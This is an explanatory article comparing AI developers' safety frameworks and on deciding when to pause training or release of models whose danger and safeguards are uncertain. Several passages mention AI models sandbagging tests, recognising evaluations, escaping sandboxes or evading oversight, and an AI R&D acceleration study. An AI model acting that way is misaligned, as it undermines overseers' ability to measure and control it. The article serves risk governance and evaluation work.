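# When to pause training or release of a dangerous AI model whose safeguards are unproven

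## The decision and its three options

Pausing an AI model means stopping or postponing its training, its use inside the company building it, or its public release. Companies face this choice because they test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before training has finished, and may get the results before anyone knows whether the model's safeguards work.

Suppose a company is halfway through training a new model. Its staff run biology tests, and the scores lead them to suspect that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has built filters to block requests for such help and tightened security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. No serious attacker has yet tried to get past the filters or steal the weights, and the company has to decide whether to continue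 training.

The filters and the security are both safeguards, meaning measures that keep a dangerous model from causing harm. Security safeguards protect the weights from theft and tampering, and keep the model from escaping its test environment. Deployment safeguards, such as misuse filters, checks on who may have access, and monitoring, limit what users can get from the model. Training that shapes the model's behaviour, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, is also a safeguard.

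The company has three options. The first is to continue training and releasing on schedule with its current protections, and to rely on further tests to resolve the doubts. The second is precautionary activation, in which the company continues but assumes that the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It applies that threshold's safeguards before confirming that the model has crossed it. The third is to halt. In a training halt, the company stops or postpones some or all training until it has met certain conditions. In a release hold, it withholds a finished model from the public, or offers it only to selected users, until it has met similar conditions.

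Precautionary activation is possible only if a company already has safeguards to activate. In the example, the filters exist, so the company could switch them on today, but it wouldn't know how much protection they provide.

### What a company can stop

A company can make a different choice at each stage of a model's life. Training consists mainly of pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error on tasks that may involve running code and using other software. Internal deployment, the company's use of the model for its own work, including research on the next model, can begin long before customers see the model. Public release comes last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows the same order. The company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research,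 tests and monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and guards against misuse at scale after release.

Stopping one stage removes some dangers and leaves others. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, separated these dangers into two classes in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Deployment risks come from customers or the company's own employees using a model. Containment risks come from merely possessing a model, which could be stolen or could escape during internal use. The table below divides the dangers further.

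| What the company stops | Misuse by users | Theft of the weights | Harmful action by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Ends misuse by customers; employees could still misuse the model | Remains | Remains inside the company |
| Internal deployment | Ends most misuse by employees | Remains | Falls sharply, though the model can still act during tests and reinforcement learning |
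| Training | No effect on versions already in use | Remains, but the model a thief could take grows no more capable | Ends whatever the model could do during training; versions already in use can still act |

None of these stops prevents theft, because a thief can copy a model that sits idle. Anthropic planned for this risk in 2023. If a model turned out to have passed the next threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive, head of security and others would meet to decide whether to delete them.

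A stop can also be partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and safety tests went ahead. For the company in the example, a release hold alone would keep the model from a novice who wants a weapon and buys a subscription, but not from a group able to steal the model half-trained. Such a group would not need a finished model. Anthropic's 2023 threshold applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage of training, including after pretraining but before it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

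### Missing, untested and tested safeguards

A safeguard may be missing, built but untested, or tested. If it is missing and the danger is plain, the company knows what it has to build before it continues. If it has held up under serious attack, the company has grounds to proceed. The filters in the example are built but untested. They may work very well, but the company has no evidence that they do.

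To test safeguards, developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. In 2023, Anthropic required, for its more dangerous class of models, that world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject area and fail to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The attackers had to try every route that customers would have, including any service that lets a customer train the model further. Anthropic also considered controlled experiments, in which researchers would give the model to some people about as skilled as real attackers and compare how far they got with how far similar people got without it.

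Results of this kind hold only for attackers of about the same skill. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a recent example. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, against its biological weapons filters. It also built an automated system to search for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get a model to break its rules. In October it reported that it had met its goal of an in-house method that finds at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic had set that goal because it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could then imitate, including state-sponsored teams. Even if a filter has withstood hundreds of bounty hunters, the company cannot be sure it would withstand an intelligence service.

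Other industries gather such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models continues. It offers initial guidelines, which OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn into rules. The company treats a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. One option for checking the argument is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a company with access close to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations such access, including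 to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

The unproven case is so hard because the danger is usually in doubt as well as the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended.

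Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that no one can put a firm upper limit on what a model can do, and that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of dangerous knowledge even though it has that knowledge. The company in the example can therefore expect to wait months for better evidence on either question, and that evidence may not settle it. If the company continues training while it waits, it is in effect choosing the first option.

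### Deciding in advance

In September 2023, Anthropic published an early frontier safety framework, a policy in which a company sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and attached stricter safeguards to each higher level. It promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

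The promise came with a procedure. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests so that they would trigger about sixfold short of the real threshold. The gap left room for training to continue safely while staff ran the next round of tests. Once a test triggered, the company's next step depended on its containment measures, mostly security:

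- If sufficient measures for the next level were in place, Anthropic would make sure they were active and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause training and study whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined the level after that and put the missing measures in place.

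In the opening example, this procedure would allow training to continue if the tightened security was "sufficient", though it is unclear whether someone must first have tested that security by attacking it. Internal and public deployment would both have to wait until red-teamers had tried and failed to get past the filters.

Anthropic also had to choose what to measure risk against. Absolute risk is the total chance that a developer's model causes a catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much the model adds to the risk from other developers' models, and it can be small even for a very dangerous model if rivals sell something similar. In 2023 Anthropic left other companies' models out of the comparison because it didn't think their dangers would make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. It feared that including them would lead to a race to the bottom.

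Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023, described their general form, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs. The developer promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not. Karnofsky's example is close to the case at the start of this section. The "if," or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model. In practice this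 probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

Both parts are necessary because someone could get the same advice in two ways. They could jailbreak the model through the ordinary product, or they could obtain the weights and train the refusals away, which even a jailbreak-proof filter would do nothing to stop.

Karnofsky saw several advantages in deciding this early. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. Companies don't have to burden models that lack the dangerous ability with the safeguards. Engineers learn what to build and by when, and regulators get a template that companies have already tried. Anthropic also had an internal motive, which it described in 2026 as a "forcing function". Making a safeguard a condition of launch gives a growing company a reason to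 finish it.

The form works best when it is clear whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards hold. A company with suggestive test scores and untried filters knows neither. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepted that firm answers about weapons risk may not be possible until models that clearly pose it exist. He proposed that companies adopt rough commitments now and revise them often, much as they release early versions of a product. Some people would delay AI development until risk management has matured, and others would delay regulation, but Karnofsky found both options unappealing because maturity could take decades.

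It is reasonable for a company to leave its commitment open to revision while much is still unknown, but this also lets it loosen the commitment when it starts to constrain the company. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, arguing that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers.

Publishing safety frameworks has become more common among AI developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, presents the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability.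 Google DeepMind (2025) calls the main thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them.

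## What company policies say must happen

Frontier safety frameworks differ in how much evidence triggers a response and whether that response covers training as well as release. In an early edition of *Common Elements*, METR compared three developers' policies and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections were not enough to manage the risks. METR's later list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Both companies have since replaced those versions, and the early finding no longer holds in the same form for Anthropic.

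### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

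In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

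In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

The self-improvement thresholds concern the pace of research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The early sign of the Critical level is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that the model cuts the time needed for a generation's worth of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

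The required response to a High model depends on the category:

- For all three, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, and it applies them while the model is still in development.
- For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release.
- For cybersecurity, it requires those misuse safeguards too, and adds safeguards against harmful action by the model itself before large-scale internal deployment.
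- For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

None of these requirements involves halting training. The model in the opening example would reach the High level if its developer's suspicion is right. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer could then continue training with adequate security, but could not release the model until the filters were good enough.

Staff write a Safeguards Report to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and give evidence of how well the safeguard works and how much risk remains. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so untested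 filters should delay a launch. But the group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The High rule therefore deals fairly well with unproven safeguards but is less clear about unproven danger. OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but the group makes the final decision after weighing all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can also order a deeper study before deciding. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards before any formal decision. That falls short of precautionary activation, because OpenAI could start work on the safeguards without switching them on.

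A rule about halting training can't take effect if nobody tests the model until training is over. OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but it tests a version during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Some worrying abilities have no threshold. OpenAI places five in a separate group for further research, including nuclear and radiological work, survival and replication without human help, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. These five abilities do not trigger a halt by themselves, but they can change how OpenAI treats other evidence. For example, if a model sandbags, OpenAI either finds a testing method that overcomes the problem or assumes a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

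### The clause on halting development

If a model is Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

Because the clause says "specified", a literal reading would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard, before anyone had built the safeguards or shown that they worked. A company that had only described an excellent filter would satisfy the clause as fully as one that had attacked its own filter for months without breaking it.

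OpenAI's framework also has a stronger general rule that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. This implies that development must stop if evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is missing, but OpenAI does not spell that out. The framework lists possible outcomes of the Safety Advisory Group's review only for a proposed deployment, not for a training run already under way. The two rules together make a reasonable policy, but someone who wanted to resume training early could still cite the weaker one.

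In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not made that update when *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classed OpenAI's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity and judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. The post says safeguards for such a model must cover both attackers who use the model and unauthorized action by the model itself, during development and before deployment.

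OpenAI was already revising the framework by then. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting had begun because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had published no new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains in force.

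OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements. The document includes a procedure for determining whether a "systemic risk" is acceptable, and sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the new document that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

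The main exception to OpenAI's rules concerns competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the level of safeguards that it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and then meet all of these conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
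- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is a form of marginal risk reasoning, which Anthropic had rejected in 2023. OpenAI's exception applies to the level of safeguards, not to the halt clause. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so lowering that standard could end it sooner. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is also a low bar if that developer has almost no protection.

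### Anthropic's rule of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with doubt about the danger more directly, by requiring staff to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. This made precautionary activation a standing rule. Ambiguous biology results would have been enough to require stronger safeguards at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI they would go to a committee for judgement.

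Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. The trigger was still a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If a model met either condition, staff had to do a full assessment and judge whether it was unlikely to reach a threshold even with the improvements outsiders could be expected to make after its release. If they could not show this, Anthropic would apply the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need Level 4.

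It also had to check that the Level 3 safeguards worked, by evaluating whether the deployment safeguards withstood persistent attempts at misuse and whether the weights were highly protected against non-state thieves. As under the 2023 policy, the company in the opening example would have to test its filters by attacking them before release. It would also need adequate security to keep the model at all, because the policy set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying one.

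The thresholds covered weapons and AI research:

- A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both the deployment and the security safeguards of Level 3.
- A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed Level 3 security, along with a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own.
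- A model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme would probably need Level 4 safeguards for both deployment and security.
- A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least Level 4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by states.

Anthropic had not finished writing the Level 4 standard, its highest, but it promised to identify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. OpenAI's halt clause is similar, because OpenAI had also left its highest standard unfinished and promised to define it before going further. Version 2.2 set no threshold for sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk and to consider tiered access or gradual release.

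If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company's policy required it to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, starting with interim measures. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and impose stronger restrictions. It also would not train models of similar or greater ability until it had met the security standard.

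The interim measures gave Anthropic more flexibility than it had in 2023, when its policy required a pause if containment was inadequate. But a quickly assembled substitute is likely to be even less tested than the safeguard it replaces, so a company needs to explain why it trusts any substitute it relies on.

### Anthropic's current policy

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, no longer contains the unconditional promise to pause. For each capability threshold, it lists both the measures Anthropic plans to take and those it recommends for the whole industry. The company will not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it has separately committed to staying in line with them if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

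For a model that could help a novice with a known type of weapon, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for every developer. It plans to maintain or improve its Level 3 protections, including misuse filters at least as robust as its first ones, access checks for trusted users, and continued red-teaming. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will, because attackers adapt.

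Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments diverge for more dangerous models. One threshold covers models that could stand in for the few hundred world-leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Such a model could let a team with millions of dollars design and use a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that would defeat even well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The company itself promises protections at least as strong as those at its own Level 3, applied to more kinds of use, and policy proposals for detecting such threats early.

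For automated research, there is a similar gap between the recommended measures and Anthropic's own plan. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. The recommended measures would stop even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, from getting significant help to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the findings. In May 2025, it had made state-proof security a minimum requirement for a comparable threshold.

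Anthropic grades its own progress on its published goals, but these goals are not hard commitments, and missing one does not by itself stop a training run.

The decision now depends heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic publishes its assessment of the overall risk from its models, given their abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the protections in place. It must also give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. It may redact sensitive details, and it aims to have credible outsiders review the reports.

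A Risk Report can cover more than a threshold can, including a model's value to medicine or cyberdefence and weak protections that work well together. Readers can also examine the report's reasoning, whereas a bare statement that a model falls below a threshold gives them little to examine. But the method works poorly when safeguards are unproven, because Anthropic must estimate the risk to weigh it against the benefits, and an untested filter makes that estimate unreliable. Version 2.2 specified what the company should do when it could not rule out the danger. Weighing risks against benefits provides no such default, and large expected benefits could justify continuing despite a risk that nobody has measured well.

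Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It therefore asks developers for strong arguments instead of setting fixed safety levels, but accepts that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

The table compares the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

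| Policy | Trigger | Release rule | Training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | The company determines that the model has crossed the threshold | Safeguards must first sufficiently minimize the risk | Training may continue with High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical level | The company determines that the model has crossed the threshold | Safeguards must first sufficiently minimize the risk | Halt until the company has specified Critical-standard safeguards; they must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
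| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Staff cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Safeguards must pass an assessment; if they are missing, interim measures, then withdrawal | No training of similar or more capable models until the company meets the security standard |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model reaches a threshold in the company's table | Planned protections, and a published judgement of benefits and risks | The same judgement; no unconditional halt |

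### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's rules centre on plans to reduce risk. In late July 2026, the company's *Frontier safety* web page listed version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April, as the newest. On that page, the company promises to detect when models reach the framework's capability levels, prepare plans for mitigating severe risks when they do, and involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". A mitigation plan could include delaying a release or stopping a training run, but a promise to prepare one does not commit the company to either.

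Google DeepMind also says it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable. In April it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside its existing critical capability levels. More levels can give a company more chances to act before a model becomes extremely dangerous, but they do not establish how much evidence the company needs before it continues.

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a higher standard of security against misuse, which starts from Level 2 on RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But it finds the framework's section on governance thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This matters for unproven safeguards because, if the same company builds a filter, assesses it and decides whether the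 remaining risk is acceptable, how firm the rule is depends on how willing its staff are to find against their own product.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats loss of control as its own risk category, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with much of that danger through the safeguards it attaches to other abilities. This difference can affect what triggers a response. If a model evaded human oversight but had no unusual skill in biology or hacking, it would fall within Meta's loss-of-control category. OpenAI would place the same behaviour in its research categories, which have no threshold for halting development.

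## Establishing how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work

Each of these policies depends on findings about how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies seldom get a clear answer to either question, so the standard of evidence they choose often determines what they do.

### How much evidence of danger is enough

A company can wait to act until it has shown that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It can act earlier, when it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, or earlier still, when it expects the model to cross it soon. The table shows what each standard can reasonably support.

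| Standard | Typical evidence | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed the threshold | A controlled trial in which novices with the model clearly outperform novices without it | Full safeguards at once; a halt or withdrawal if they are missing |
| The company cannot rule out that it has crossed | High scores on quick tests, or trials with ambiguous results | Precautionary activation; if there is nothing to activate, a release hold or training halt while staff gather evidence |
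| The company expects a model to cross soon | Trends and forecasts | Building and testing safeguards now; postponing the next training run if they will not be ready |

Evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold justifies the most disruptive responses, but gathering it can take longer than the time between one model and the next, as Anthropic found with biological risks. A company that acts when it cannot rule out the danger avoids this wait but will have more false alarms. A false alarm causes little disruption if the company only has to switch on filters it has already built, but much more if it has to stop a training run.

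The model expected to be dangerous often does not exist yet. In that case, withholding the current model would achieve little, but the company would have a good reason to delay training the next one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly depends on the company determining that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also covered models whose danger staff could not rule out. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research goes further by counting expected progress.

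### What a test result is worth

Suppose that experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10% before anyone tests it. The available test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would correctly clear 720 of the 900 safe models. In total, 740 models would get a negative result, and 20 of those would be dangerous:

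(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.027

A negative result therefore lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.7%. Whether that is low enough to rule out the danger depends on how much harm the model could do. A company might ignore a 2.7% chance that a model writes faulty code, but not the same chance that it helps someone start an epidemic.

A positive result is also inconclusive. The test would flag 260 of the 1,000 models, of which 80 would be dangerous, or about 31%. A flagged model is therefore probably safe, although it is three times as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test. A company that waits for proof of danger would carry on after this result, while one that has to rule danger out would turn on its safeguards. About seven in ten times it did so, the safeguards would prove unnecessary.

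These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If experts had put the chance of danger at 50%, a negative result would still leave it at 20%. A second negative result would lower the 2.7% to about 0.7% if the two tests had unrelated weaknesses, but would lower it very little if both tests missed the same dangerous models.

### Why tests can understate ability

The 80% is the least certain number in this example. To measure what share of dangerous models a test catches, a company would need to try it on models already known to be dangerous, and few exist. If the test actually caught only 40%, a model that tested negative would have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous instead of 2.7%.

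Tests miss dangerous models partly because testers don't try hard enough. Attackers may have months to work on a model, and may find better tools or train it further. Anthropic used to specify how much effort its staff should make to draw out a model's abilities, for instance by using 1% of compute. In October 2024 it replaced this rule with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. The new requirement describes the goal better but is harder for outsiders to check.

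A model's own behaviour can also distort the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several ways the company's assessment could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. Relevant abilities might also change suddenly as models grow, in which case the trend across earlier models would give no warning.

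Outside assessors can ask the developer about some of these problems. METR (2025) had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of a model's abilities were not misleading. Asking helps most with facts that only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model, but the developer has to answer truthfully and completely.

Tests also lose their value when models score near the maximum. LessWrong forum user wunan shared a complaint about a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. The complaint was that the model scored near the maximum on all of the developer's tests of AI research ability, so they provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of research.

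Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automated check but very rarely passed a manual review. High scores on quick tests are therefore a good reason to investigate further, but on their own they are weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Early-warning tests and safety margins

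An early-warning test is one that a model should trigger before it reaches the real threshold. The distance between the two is a safety margin, which gives the company time to test further and prepare safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a sixfold margin in effective compute with new tests after every fourfold increase. A model that only just avoided triggering one test would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold when it was next tested. This works only if ability grows predictably with effective compute and the test is accurate.

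Anthropic gave up the fixed margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also stopped using tests chosen in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Instead, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold, including informal estimates of how further training would change the results. The company also lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over improving the tests.

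An early warning can prompt more testing without triggering safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", because it no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first set, needed stronger protections. Reaching the checkpoint would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. A checkpoint is useful when a company expects later models to be dangerous but has no reason to think the current one is.

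### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The best-documented attempt to apply these standards concerns AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

Part of the threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as one year bringing the gains that would normally take two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean roughly an 81-fold gain in one year, or nine times nine. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily bring twice as much progress.

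To meet the threshold, progress must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

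#### The August disagreement

In the public version of its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

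After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

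A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. On this evidence, Anthropic would have had to act in August under a rule that required it to rule out the danger, but not under one that required proof of the danger.

#### METR's November assessment

On 5 November, METR published a much larger study of the same question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including test scores and computing power. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

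METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its method, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

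thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, quotes METR's reasoning at length. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this finding.

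METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The employees had answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

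There are good reasons to doubt the factor of two:

- **Training size.** The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With an allowance for that jump, the test scores imply a factor of only about 1.4, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.
- **Comparison with rivals.** METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.
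- **Choice of tasks.** The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate progress on messier work.
- **Choice of baseline.** Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, doubling that pace would not necessarily double the fastest extended pace, as Anthropic's threshold requires.

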